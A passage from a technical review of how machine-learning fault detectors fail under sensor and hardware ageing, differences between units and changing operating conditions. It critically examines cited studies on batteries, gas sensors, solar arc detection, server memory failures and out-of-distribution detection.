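The ship-motor corrections assume that a change adds the same amount to every residual, but the effect of ageing often depends on the operating conditions. A battery cell with an internal resistance of 1 milliohm loses 0.1 volts when it delivers 100 amperes. If its resistance grows to 1.5 milliohms, the loss at that current is 0.15 volts. A model trained on the new cell then has a residual of −0.05 volts at 100 amperes, −0.01 volts at 20 amperes and zero at rest, so no single offset can correct all three.

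Yang (2025), in *A Physics-Aware Attention LSTM Autoencoder for Early Fault Diagnosis of Battery Systems*, therefore added mileage, as a measure of age, to an autoencoder built from LSTM cells, which keep a memory as they read a time series. The model multiplies and divides selected sensor readings by the vehicle's mileage and also feeds the mileage into the network's compressed summary of the data. On recordings from real electric vehicles, both networks raised false alarms on about 5% of healthy samples. The autoencoder without mileage caught 15% of early faults, while the version with mileage caught 41% and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.87.

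This supports using age as an input, but if the faulty vehicles had unusual mileages, the gain could come from the network partly separating them by mileage alone, a shortcut like those in the bearing data. Even the better network missed more than half of the faults.

Age and damage can also affect different measurements. In *Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (2026), Wong, Weng and colleagues analysed 25 battery modules from a grid storage site. Each module had 14 groups of cells, and a later examination had found one faulty group in each. Current, voltage range and temperature varied from day to day, which changes a cell's apparent capacity and resistance even if its health is constant. Wong and colleagues used a regression model to remove these effects, then compared the faulty groups with the others.

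Capacity and its rate of decline differed significantly between faulty and healthy groups, but internal resistance did not. A detector that monitors only resistance, a common choice for batteries, might have tracked the ageing of these modules but missed their faults. Using capacity instead is not a simple solution, because healthy cells also lose capacity and the values for faulty and healthy groups overlapped.

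### A gas detector after 30 and 60 days

In *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how sensor ageing affects a neural detector. Overheating lithium batteries release gases such as hydrogen and carbon monoxide before they catch fire. The detector's chip has four tin-oxide sensors at different temperatures, whose electrical resistance changes in the presence of gas. A neural network uses the pattern of these changes to identify which of four gases is present, if any, and estimate its concentration.

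Luo and colleagues trained the network on recordings from the new chip, then ran the chip continuously and tested the same network after 30 and 60 days. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Age of the chip | Gas present or not | Type of gas | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 30 days | 97.6% | 80.6% | 57.7% |
| 60 days | 94.8% | 53.6% | 30.7% |

An ordinary LSTM network did much worse after 30 days, scoring 35.5% on identifying the type of gas. Luo and colleagues suggest that the heat made the tin oxide grains grow and altered the heating elements. Over the 60 days, the sensors' resistance in clean air rose and their response to gas weakened.

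The network's first processing step subtracts a moving baseline from the logarithm of the resistance, much as the continuous correction does for the ship motors. This removes the rise in clean-air resistance but can't restore the lost sensitivity. Detecting gas requires only a noticeable departure from the baseline, while estimating its concentration depends on the size of that departure. That would explain why detection, the most important task for a fire warning, degraded least.

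Results from another set of gas sensors also suggest that removing the baseline is not enough. *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) describes recordings of three substances made with 62 sensors over 12 months. *LDAC-Net* (2026) reports that four standard networks identified 43% to 59% of the samples correctly from the raw signals. Using differences between earlier and later readings, which cancel a slowly moving baseline, raised the accuracy of three networks by three to nine percentage points and slightly lowered that of the fourth.

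Luo and colleagues used 100 labelled samples from the 60-day-old chip to raise the score for gas type from 53.6% to 83.5% and the score for concentration from 30.7% to 72.9%. Those samples apparently came from the same recordings as the test data, so the recovery may be smaller on another day. The ageing test also covers only one chip. At 20 readings a second, the 102,178 readings taken after 30 days amount to about 85 minutes, with one series of exposures for each gas. The decline is large enough to be convincing for this chip, but other chips could decline at a different speed.

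Humidity also complicates the diagnosis. When Luo and colleagues raised the relative humidity from 20% to 80%, the sensors' response to hydrogen fell by 22 to 40%, which could be mistaken for ageing. The sensors' resistance in clean air can distinguish the two, because it fell with humidity but rose with age.

Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets can hide sensor drift, just as it hides that a model has memorised bearings. *Breath-Dx* (Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods of screening for diseases with gas sensors, using breath samples collected from 1,234 people over 13 weeks. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 lower when the test samples came from different weeks than the training samples. Sensor drift may not explain the whole drop, because the mix of diagnoses also varied from week to week.

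### When the computing chip ages

Ageing can also change the network's own calculations. Transistors switch more slowly as they age, and if a result arrives after the clock cycle ends, the chip uses a wrong value. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, simulated a small network built directly into a chip with no timing margin. Its accuracy in reading handwritten digits collapsed at about a third of the worst-case ageing level. Lengthening the clock cycle by less than 3% prevented this until almost the end of the chip's life. In chips that store weights as analogue electric charge, the charge leaks and the weights change. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, measured this leakage over 60 days and simulated its effect on an image classifier. Accuracy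 fell from 93.7% to 59.6% when they only recalibrated the network's internal averages, but stayed at 91.4% when they also adjusted the voltage used to read the weights. An ordinary microcontroller stores its weights as digital values and normally runs with a timing margin, so its sensors and the machine it monitors are likely to drift long before ageing causes errors in its arithmetic.

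## What happens when the detector is installed on another unit?

A manufacturer usually trains a detector on a few units and then installs the same weights on every unit it sells. The units share a design, but no two give exactly the same readings when healthy. A new unit's readings may therefore be offset from the training data from the start, in the same way that ageing or a repair could shift them later.

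### Why identical units give different readings

Some differences between units come from manufacturing, because dimensions and electrical values vary within their tolerances, and others come from installation. Suppose a motor turns 30 times a second on a frame that resonates at 35 Hz, with a damping ratio of 5%. A second motor of the same model stands on a softer floor, which makes its mounting 20% less stiff. Its resonance drops to about 31 Hz, close to the shaft speed, so the same slight unbalance moves it 2.8 times as far as the first. A detector trained on the first motor could easily report the second as faulty.

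The sensor's position also affects the signal. An accelerometer measures motion along one axis, so one mounted at 60° to the direction of vibration registers only half of it. In electrical equipment, cable length has a similar effect, because a cable's inductance, typically about one microhenry per metre, resists rapid changes in current. At 40 kHz, ten metres of cable add an impedance of about 2.5 ohms and fifty metres add about 13, so the same electrical noise is weaker at the end of the longer cable.

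Firmware can change the readings while the hardware stays the same. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's data centres, where an update renamed the error message "gpu-pcie-bus-error" to "nvfdpilot-gpu-pcie-bus-error". A model that looks up messages in a fixed list would treat the new name as unknown, although it refers to the same fault.

### How a few units can cause most of the false alarms

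In the earlier example of a fixed alarm limit, healthy residuals had a standard deviation of 1, the limit was 3, and a fault moved the mean to 5. Now give every unit in a fleet its own constant offset, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A unit with no offset still has a false alarm rate of 0.135%, but the average over the fleet is

1 − Φ(3 / √2) = 1.7%

which is almost 13 times as high. About one unit in six has an offset above +1, and these units produce 84% of all false alarms. The 2.3% of units with an offset above +2 produce more than a third.

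Another 2.3% of units have an offset below −2. Their detectors miss at least half of all faults but almost never raise a false alarm, so a manufacturer that looks only at alarms would count these units among its best.

Testing a few units may not reveal either group. If ten units all work well, the 95% upper limit on the share of problem units is still 26%, no matter how many hours of data each one supplied.

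### How an electric arc appears in the current

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for a house or the grid. If a connector between panels corrodes or works loose, the current can jump the gap as an electric arc and start a fire. A fuse doesn't react, because this kind of arc doesn't increase the current. *A Lightweight, Transferable, and Self-Adaptive Framework for Intelligent DC Arc-Fault Detection* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural detector that runs inside the inverter and shuts the panels down when it finds an arc.

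An inverter switches the current on and off thousands of times a second, which leaves narrow peaks in the current's frequency spectrum. An arc burns irregularly and raises the level across a wide band of frequencies. Starting the inverter, switching a load or disconnecting from the grid can also cause brief broadband noise, so a simple limit on high-frequency energy would raise false alarms.

The inverter's chip has 133 kB of working memory and 1 MB of permanent storage. Its program cuts the measured current into short frames of L readings and computes the spectrum of each frame. It then converts the magnitude |X| at each frequency to a logarithmic scale,

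B = 10 · log₁₀(|X| / L)

and adds up neighbouring pairs of values to shorten the list. On this scale, a sensor that reads everything 10% too high adds the same small constant at every frequency. A different switching frequency moves the peaks themselves, which is harder to correct.

A convolutional network slides small filters along this spectrum and outputs the probability of an arc. Yang and colleagues compared two versions, the larger of which has only about 6,800 weights. To avoid reacting to brief disturbances, the program counts consecutive frames that look like an arc and raises an alarm only when the count passes a limit. In two tests with arcs at different points along a string of panels, the current stopped about 1.36 seconds after the arc began. The counter does not prevent false alarms on a unit whose healthy current always resembles an arc.

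### From the laboratory to the roof

Yang and colleagues recorded normal operation under 35 conditions that tend to cause false alarms, along with artificial arcs at various currents and voltages. Over several random splits of these data, the network's accuracy was 0.9999, and its precision and recall were both 0.9996. When they ran it on the actual chip, it raised no false alarms under any of the 35 conditions and caught every arc.

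These figures imply that roughly one test frame in eight contained an arc and that the network wrongly flagged about one healthy frame in 17,000. But the splits were random, so, as with the bearing data, the score mainly measures how well the network classifies other frames from the recordings it was trained on.

The group then tested the detector on rooftop panels at the company, where its precision was 21%, or almost four false alarms for every real one. The laboratory had used a power supply that imitates solar panels, but its current has a different spectrum from a real panel's, even at the same amperage.

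Precision also depends on how common arcs were in the rooftop test, which Yang and colleagues do not report. If arcs again made up an eighth of the cases and the detector caught them all, it raised a false alarm on 54% of the healthy cases.

More laboratory data would probably not have prevented this. When Yang and colleagues trained the network on larger and larger sets, its test loss followed the curve

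L(N) = a · N^(−0.37) + L∞

where N is the number of training frames, a is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains however much data they add. They estimate that adding 220,000 frames to the existing 230,000 would lower the loss only from 0.0010 to 0.0009. By this measure they had enough data, but the curve describes only frames from the laboratory.

Fine-tuning (further training on new data) raised precision on the roof to 95%. Under the same assumptions as before, that is a false alarm rate of about 0.75%. However, a network that misses many arcs can still have high precision if it raises few false alarms. Yang and colleagues do not report how many arcs the network missed on the roof, or whether they tested it on recordings left out of the fine-tuning.

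### False alarms in the field

The detector now runs in many homes. Yang and colleagues write that it works reliably on most devices, but that a small subset raised false alarms because of unusual conditions at their sites. Even within this subset, the number of false alarms over one month varied widely. The example with random offsets would produce the same pattern.

Each time a device detects a possible arc, it sends the frame to a central server along with readings such as voltage and load. At first, experts checked these cases by hand, with confirmation from the owners, but the company now uses a program that applies the experts' rules. Engineers then fine-tune the network on the confirmed false alarms. They install the new version on a few devices, and on the rest only if it consistently does better than the old one. According to Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning restored precision in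 every case they observed, without any change to the network's structure.

This process starts with an alarm, so a device that misses an arc sends nothing. Training on the verified false alarms therefore gives the network no information about missed arcs, and it pushes the network towards raising fewer alarms in general. The trial on a few devices might not reveal the harm because it monitors alarms and false shutdowns, so a version that missed more arcs could look like an improvement.

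Seven of the eight authors work for the manufacturer, EcoFlow, which also funded the study. The 21% figure is credible partly because it reflects badly on the company's product. The authors' claim that the updates keep the detector "effectively 100% reliable" needs stronger evidence, such as tests that deliberately create arcs on a sample of customers' roofs before and after an update.

### Moving to an inverter with a different switching frequency

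Yang and colleagues also moved the detector from an inverter that switches at 40 kHz to one that switches at 25 kHz. The peaks in the new inverter's spectrum appear at frequencies where the old one was quiet. Starting from the weights w₀ of the old network, they adjusted the weights w to minimise

α · (error on the new inverter) + (error on the old inverter) + λ · Σ(w − w₀)²

The sum includes the error on the old inverter so that the network does not forget what it learned there. The last term keeps the weights close to their old values, and the constants α and λ set the balance between the terms.

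Performance on the new inverter rose quickly with more labelled data and levelled off once that data reached 0.5% to 1% of the 218,000 frames recorded on it, or about 1,100 to 2,200 frames. Using 30% of the old inverter's data for the original training worked almost as well as using 80%. Performance on the old inverter declined gradually as the share of new data grew, so a manufacturer may still need a separate version of the detector for each inverter model.

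Collecting one per cent of the frames may still require most of the laboratory work. If Yang and colleagues picked the frames at random from all the recordings, the selection probably included some from nearly every experiment. Engineers collecting a similar set would still have to run the inverter under nearly all the same conditions and create arcs on it. A more realistic test would take labels from a few experiments and evaluate the method on the others. The comparison also covers only two types of inverter, with the same sensor placement and sampling rate, so it does not show how well the method works when the sensor setup differs.

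### Memory errors on three server platforms

In a data centre, identical memory modules may sit in servers with different processors. These modules occasionally return wrong bits. Each module stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, and the processor's memory controller uses them to repair many of these errors. The server logs each corrected error, but an uncorrectable error may crash it. Operators therefore train models to recognise patterns of corrected errors that precede an uncorrectable one.

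*Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses logs from about 250,000 servers in Huawei's data centres. The servers used two Intel platforms, Purley and Whitley, and Huawei's ARM-based K920 platform. Corrected errors had occurred in more than 90,000 memory modules.

Each memory chip in these modules sends its data over four wires in eight steps. On Purley, uncorrectable errors were most common among modules whose corrected errors had affected two wires and two steps, with the steps four apart. On Whitley, the riskiest pattern was four wires and five steps, and the spacing between steps hardly mattered. Most uncorrectable errors on Purley came from modules with a fault in one chip, but on Whitley and K920 most came from modules with faults in several chips.

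Yu and colleagues suspect that the platforms' different error-correcting codes are the reason. Some codes can repair any error from a single chip, but with a weaker code, one broken chip can crash the server. The same log entry can therefore indicate a low risk on one processor and a high risk on another, even with identical memory modules. This is concept drift in the sense used earlier.

Yu and colleagues trained several models for each platform to predict failures in the following 30 days. The table shows the model with the highest F1 for each platform. They left out modules that failed without any earlier corrected errors, so the last column adjusts for these.

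| Platform | F1 | Precision | Share of predictable failures caught | Share of all failing modules caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purley | 0.64 | 54% | 80% | 58% |
| Whitley | 0.50 | 53% | 49% | 21% |
| K920 | 0.54 | 51% | 57% | 47% |

Precision is nearly the same on all three platforms, and the models differ mainly in how many failures they catch. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, because Purley had more than 2,000 failing modules and Whitley had just over 400.

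Yu and colleagues tested each model on the platform that supplied its training data, so these results do not show how well a model transfers to another platform. The different error patterns give good reason to expect that a model trained on Purley would do worse on Whitley, but the study did not measure how much worse.

Yu and colleagues do give a formula that shows what a failed transfer could cost. When a model predicts a failure, operators move the server's virtual machines elsewhere, and the study assumes that this interrupts one in ten of them. The share of interruptions that the predictions prevent is then

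(1 − 0.1 / precision) · (share of failures caught)

On the Purley platform, the predictions reduce interruptions by 65%. If a model still caught 80% of the failures on a new platform but its precision fell to 5%, its predictions would increase interruptions by 80%.

### Later tests on servers

Later studies of memory failures still leave the question of transfer largely open. In *M2-MFP*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained their method on five months of logs from Purley and Whitley and tested it on the following four months. It reached an F1 of 0.36 on Purley and 0.24 on Whitley. These scores are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues, because Xie and colleagues predicted failures within seven days instead of 30. They also did not train on one platform and test on the other, but their results suggest that a method's advantage can depend on the platform. An ordinary convolutional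 network scored only a third as high as their method on Purley (0.12) but almost as high on Whitley (0.21). Only about 70 Whitley modules failed during the test months, so the Whitley figures are imprecise.

*MemSeer* (2025) presents a predictor for data centres that mix ARM and Intel x86 processors. It reports an F1 score 17.3% higher than earlier methods, but this does not measure how well the predictor works on hardware it wasn't trained on. *SmartMem*, a memory-failure prediction competition at The Web Conference 2025, still listed differences between manufacturers and platforms among the main difficulties.

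Wen and colleagues measured transfer between server platforms, although for a different task. Their model identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty in a server that Google has already taken out of service. They first trained it on servers with Nvidia's H100 chip, then fine-tuned it for the newer H200 as data came in. The table shows its accuracy per repair job on H200 servers.

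| Method | When the H200 became available | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' rules | 60% | not reported |
| Earlier model, no training on other platforms | 52% | 75% |
| Model first trained on the H100 | 72% | 94% |

Without earlier training on another platform, the learned model at first did worse than the engineers' rules. Pretraining on H100 data raised its accuracy by 20 percentage points, to 72%, but it still got more than a quarter of the jobs wrong until more H200 data arrived. The 72% was measured after some fine-tuning on early H200 servers, so it is not the accuracy of an unchanged H100 model. The earlier model may also differ in other ways, so some of the gain may not come from the H100 data.

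Much of this model's input is text, such as the names of errors and failed tests. A language model converts each name into a list of numbers, and similar names get similar numbers. The two versions of the bus error message, for example, have a similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical. On another platform, removing these text features lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.44. A vibration sensor doesn't produce names like these, so the result may not apply to motors and gearboxes.

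### One model for many machines

Zou and colleagues, whose results for unseen speeds and loads appeared earlier, ran the broadest test on rotating machinery. They feed vibration signals, spectra and a description of the machine, including its speed and bearing dimensions, into a language model with about three billion weights. The program then chooses the fault whose written description best matches the result. When they pooled their ten public datasets and split them at random, the model identified the bearing's condition correctly in 99.4% of cases.

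They then withheld one collection at a time, trained the model on the other nine and tested it on the machine left out. Afterwards, they fine-tuned the model on five labelled samples from that machine for each health state in each of up to three operating conditions. The table shows the accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Withheld collection | Naming the condition, before | After | Healthy or faulty, before | After |
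|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 33% | 69% | 74% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 41% | 82% | 63% | 88% |
| JNU | 48% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| MFPT | 48% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| MAFAULDA | 42% | 60% | 65% | 77% |
| XJTU | 20% | 96% | 68% | 99% |
| IMS | 44% | 75% | 69% | 83% |
| HUST | 28% | 57% | 76% | 83% |
| SQV | 63% | 99% | 86% | 99% |
| SDUST | 31% | 66% | 91% | 90% |

Before fine-tuning, the model named the condition correctly in 40% of cases on average, and Zou and colleagues conclude that it can't yet diagnose an unknown machine reliably. They consider it more robust at telling healthy from faulty, but its average of 73% on that task is hardly better than the 71% that always answering "faulty" would score on the pooled test data. Even its 91% on SDUST may be hardly better than always answering "faulty". That collection has three types of fault at three levels of severity, so this would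 score 90% if each combination is as common as the healthy state.

SQV gave the best result for naming the condition. Zou and colleagues suggest that this machine resembles some in the training data, with the same type of bearing and a similar speed. If so, adding more machines to the training data would help mainly when one of them is similar to the new machine.

Fine-tuning raised the averages to 80% for naming the condition and 92% for telling healthy from faulty. The gains were smaller on MAFAULDA and HUST, which cover many more operating conditions than the three that supplied samples. More labels did not always help at first. With three samples per state and condition instead of five, accuracy at telling healthy from faulty on SQV fell from 86% to 75%.

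These gains probably overstate what a plant could expect. The fine-tuning samples came from the same collections as the test data, often from the same bearings, so the model may have learned to recognise individual bearings. Zou and colleagues also do not show how a model without the broad training would perform after fine-tuning on the same few samples, so the other nine collections' share of the gain is unknown. And a plant with a new, healthy machine has no labelled faults from it to use for fine-tuning.

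Broad training seems to help more with new operating conditions than with new machines. On the Paderborn data, Zou and colleagues compared their model with published results for eight other methods, again using conditions absent from training. Their model averaged 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary training and 72% for the best method designed for changing conditions, but it reached only 65% at the lowest speed. The same bearings appeared in both the training and test data.

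The model is also far too large for most monitoring devices. Even at one byte per weight, its three billion weights take up about 3 GB, more than 20,000 times the working memory of the chip in the solar inverter.

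## Can the device tell that conditions have changed?

A detector that fails in new conditions would do less harm if the device could detect the change and warn the crew. The simplest candidate for a warning signal is a drop in the network's confidence. A classifier computes a score for each health state and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its confidence is the highest of these. Confidence usually rises when the readings are far enough from the training data, so a drop in confidence is not a reliable warning.

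### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a classifier uses only the vibration level x, in millimetres per second, and its training data range from 1 to 5. Its score for "faulty" exceeds its score for "healthy" by 2(x − 3), which makes the probability of a fault

1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 3)))

This gives 50% at a level of 3, 88% at 4 and 98% at 5. At a level of 10, twice the highest value in training, it gives 99.9999%. Such a reading could come from a healthy machine running at higher speed or from a loose sensor, and the training data contains no examples near it.

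Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that most common networks can be highly confident about inputs far from their training data. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, the differences between the class scores grow in proportion to the factor, so the confidence approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in that region. Identical slopes would be very unusual in a trained network.

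Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on photographs.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values and most sensor readings have a maximum. Even when Hein and colleagues clipped the enlarged noise back to the valid range, however, the networks were still more than 95% confident on about 99% of it. Confidence was also high on ordinary images unlike the training data. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of the same kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

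They then trained the network to give low confidence on noise. With the same type of limit, only 12% of the house numbers passed. But for pictures of other everyday objects, which resemble the training data more closely, the share that passed fell only from 72% to 71%. A motor at a slightly higher load is more like the second case.

### Scoring a single reading

An out-of-distribution detector computes a separate score for how unlike the training data a reading is. One option is the distance from the centre of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two features x and y, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation ρ, it is

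d = √((x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²))

Suppose a motor's vibration and current have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. A reading with both values 2 standard deviations above their means has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the training mean. If vibration is 2 standard deviations above its mean and current is 2 below, the distance is 8.9, although each value is just as far from its own mean as before. The distance can also be computed from a network's internal features, but it then misses any change that the network has filtered out.

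Reconstruction error is another such score. An autoencoder usually reproduces familiar readings better than unfamiliar ones, and the bench grinder's detector relies on this difference. A high error can therefore indicate a fault or new conditions.

A third approach trains several networks and measures how much they disagree. The program averages their probabilities for each class and computes the entropy of the averages,

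H = −Σ p · ln p

If four networks all give 99.9% to the same one of two classes, the entropy H of their average prediction is 0.008. If two are certain of an inner-ring fault and two of an outer-ring fault, H is 0.69. Each network may still be overconfident far from the training data, in which case H rises only if the networks choose different classes.

Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues compared such methods on the Case Western bearing data in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery* (2024). They trained on five of six health states and counted how many segments of the sixth exceeded an entropy limit, leaving out each state in turn. They tested two ensembles of four networks, a network run ten times with random parts switched off (dropout), and a Bayesian network, which draws some of its weights at random for each run.

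| Method | Segments of the unknown state flagged | Segments of known states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with two network designs | 97.5% | 10.3% |
| Ensemble with one design | 93.9% | 14.6% |
| Dropout | 71.4% | 9.0% |
| Bayesian network | 70.4% | 14.9% |

In a plant where one segment in 100 came from an unknown state, only 9% of the best ensemble's flags would be correct. A different limit reduced its false-flag rate to 1.8% and still caught 89% of the unknown segments, but Jalayer and colleagues tuned that limit on examples of the supposedly unknown state.

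They also split overlapping segments at random, which causes the data leakage described earlier, so the ensembles might flag a new recording of a known state more often. Each state comes from its own bearings, so the ensembles may have reacted to an unfamiliar bearing as much as to an unfamiliar fault.

In another experiment, Jalayer and colleagues added noise to the signals. In most cases, the ensembles flagged 80% to 100% of the noisy segments when the noise had about three times the power of the signal. Detection fell sharply when the signal was three times as strong as the noise, because those segments looked much like the originals.

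### What familiar data alone can teach

All these scores depend on an assumption about where unfamiliar readings will lie, because the training data contain none. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar data alone. They consider a set of possible pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. The task is learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error on every pair in the set approaches the lowest error its type of model can reach on that pair.

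If the set includes every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, the task is not learnable, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose readings near 3 can come from either one. Flagging them reduces the total error only if they come from the unfamiliar distribution often enough, and familiar data contain no information about how often that happens.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even when overlap is excluded, ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital sensor technically meets this condition, but ten features stored with 16 bits each have about 10^48 possible combinations. If there are only a few possible familiar distributions, the task is learnable when a single rule comes close to the lowest error on the familiar data and on every possible unfamiliar distribution at once. They conclude that nobody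 should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. Even an algorithm that can use any rule and collect as many samples as each case requires can fail when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar readings do not overlap. However many readings it has, unfamiliar ones could fall between them, at points where no reading has yet occurred. An algorithm that accepts those points may miss unfamiliar readings, but one that rejects them also rejects new familiar readings.

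Further assumptions make the task learnable:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | A rule that works |
|---|---|
| A known minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar readings | Accept everything closer to a training reading than the gap |
| The density of the familiar readings changes only gradually, at a known maximum rate | Accept regions where training readings are dense |
| The familiar readings have a continuous density and fill a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points | Accept everything that lies between training readings |

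For the first two assumptions, Garov and Chaudhuri can also state in advance how many samples are enough, if the familiar readings lie in a region of known size. That number may be impractically large. For example, if each of ten features ranges over ten times the gap, the region contains ten billion cells one gap wide.

A gap between the old and new readings is plausible when a motor jumps from 10 to 30 turns a second, but not when a pit grows from nothing, because its first readings overlap with healthy ones. Convexity can fail on a machine with two speed settings, because a reading halfway between those for the two settings may belong to neither.

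These theorems apply to decisions about single readings. A batch can reveal a change even if none of its readings is unusual on its own. If a shift raises the mean by one standard deviation, a limit that 0.1% of the old readings exceed will flag only 1.8% of the new ones, but the average of 20 new readings will usually be clearly higher than the old conditions would produce.

### Comparing batches and streams

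A drift detector compares recent readings with a reference set. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test computes, for every possible value, the share of readings below it in each set, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. With 100 independent readings in each set, the probability of a difference above 0.28 is about 0.1% if nothing has changed. For normally distributed readings, a shift of one standard deviation produces a true difference of 0.38, and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations produces a true difference of 0.04.

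The test handles one feature at a time, so it can miss a change in how features relate to each other, for example if vibration no longer rises with current. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect this. It uses a function k that is 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and computes

(average k within the old set) + (average k within the new set) − 2 · (average k between the sets)

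If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. The calculation uses a lot of memory and time. A reference set of 1,000 readings with ten features takes up 40 kB at four bytes per number, which is most of the grinder node's 64 kB. Comparing it with 1,000 new readings requires calculating k a million times for the last term alone.

Both tests need someone to choose the batch size. A large batch delays detection, while a small one makes small shifts hard to detect. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) avoids a fixed choice by keeping a window of recent values and comparing the average of its older part with the average of its newer part. The window grows until the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and then the program discards the older part and reports a drift.

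Even if conditions never change, a test with a false alarm probability of 0.1% that runs once a minute will raise 1.4 false alarms a day on average. A conformal test martingale limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. It ranks each new reading by how unusual it is compared with all earlier ones and converts the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, with small values for very unusual readings. If nothing has changed, and the readings are as likely to arrive in one order as in any other, every value of p is equally likely.

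The program then keeps a running score of the evidence against this. It starts the score at 1 and multiplies it by 1 / (2√p) after each reading. If nothing has changed, this factor averages exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. After a change, strange readings become common. A reading with p = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, so five in a row multiply it by 3,125.

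### How many readings a test needs

The size of the smallest detectable shift depends on the number of independent readings. Suppose a test compares the average of n readings with a known healthy mean, and looks only for an increase. To detect a shift of δ, it needs

n = ((z₁ + z₂) · σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the readings. For a false alarm probability of 0.001, z₁ is 3.09, and for a 90% chance of detecting the shift, z₂ is 1.28. With σ = 1, a shift of 1 takes about 19 readings and a shift of 0.1 about 1,900. If the healthy mean is itself an estimate from a sample of the same size, both numbers double.

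At one window every six seconds, collecting 1,900 independent windows would take a little over three hours. But consecutive windows from one machine resemble each other. If the correlation between neighboring windows is 0.9 and shrinks by that same factor with each further step, the test needs 19 times as many windows, which take about two and a half days to collect.

Variation between days is a bigger problem because more readings on the same day do not average it out. Suppose the daily mean of a healthy machine varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 because of the weather. If a test treated the day's 14,400 windows as independent, its limit would be about 0.026, and a healthy machine would exceed it on about 40% of days. To detect a lasting shift of 0.1 reliably, the test needs about 19 days of data. The Ottawa bearing data have a similar structure. Vieira and colleagues note that a test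 set of up to 240 segments comes from only 24 recordings, and that many of the segments get very similar scores. The smallest detectable shift would be 0.28 standard deviations with 240 independent values, but it is 0.89 with 24.

Correlation between readings also invalidates the martingale's guarantee, which assumes that their order doesn't matter. An engineer can reduce the correlation by keeping only widely spaced readings or using one average per day, but detecting a change then takes longer.

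Some small shifts do too little harm to justify the time needed to detect them. In the earlier example with an alarm limit of 3, an offset of +0.1 raises the false alarm rate only from 0.135% to 0.19%, and an offset of −0.1 raises the miss rate from 2.3% to 2.9%. An offset of 1 in either direction causes far more errors and takes about 19 independent readings to detect.

### When a fault looks like a new condition

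A fault changes the distribution of the readings, and so can a change in operating conditions. If a partly blocked duct and a hot summer both raise a motor's temperature by 7 °C and affect its other readings equally, no calculation based on those readings can distinguish them. Collecting more of these readings would give stronger evidence that something has changed, but would not show which of the two was the cause.

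*Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) tests four common anomaly detectors on simulated data from a steel mill that rolls strip to different thicknesses. The detectors were trained on the mill's first product, which accounts for the first 8,000 of the 10,000 samples. The mill then switches to a second product, a bearing fails during that product's run, and two more products follow. The detectors tended to flag the new products as well as the failure.

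They then ran a drift detector on the motor currents and torques, which estimated how far the new distribution was from the old one. It detected all four changes, after 10, 50, 42 and 15 samples, and the failure was the one that took 50. The detector's output did not show which change was the failure.

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues retrained a classifier after each change and computed how much each sensor contributed to its decisions. During the failure, the contributions of current and torque at the damaged rolling stand changed clearly, which could give an operator a reason to investigate. An automatic test on the contributions also detected changes at two healthy stands, which were probably false alarms.

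The retraining used labels that marked each sample as normal or anomalous. Anyone with those labels could find the failure by counting the anomalous samples, which made up 77% of the total during the failure, compared with 6% to 13% for the new products. The strip width and thickness recorded by the mill's controls gave a simpler clue that required no labels. Three of the changes coincided with a new width and thickness, but both were unchanged when the failure began.

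### Information that can separate the two

That clue works only if no fault begins when the product changes. Every other source of extra information depends on a similar condition.

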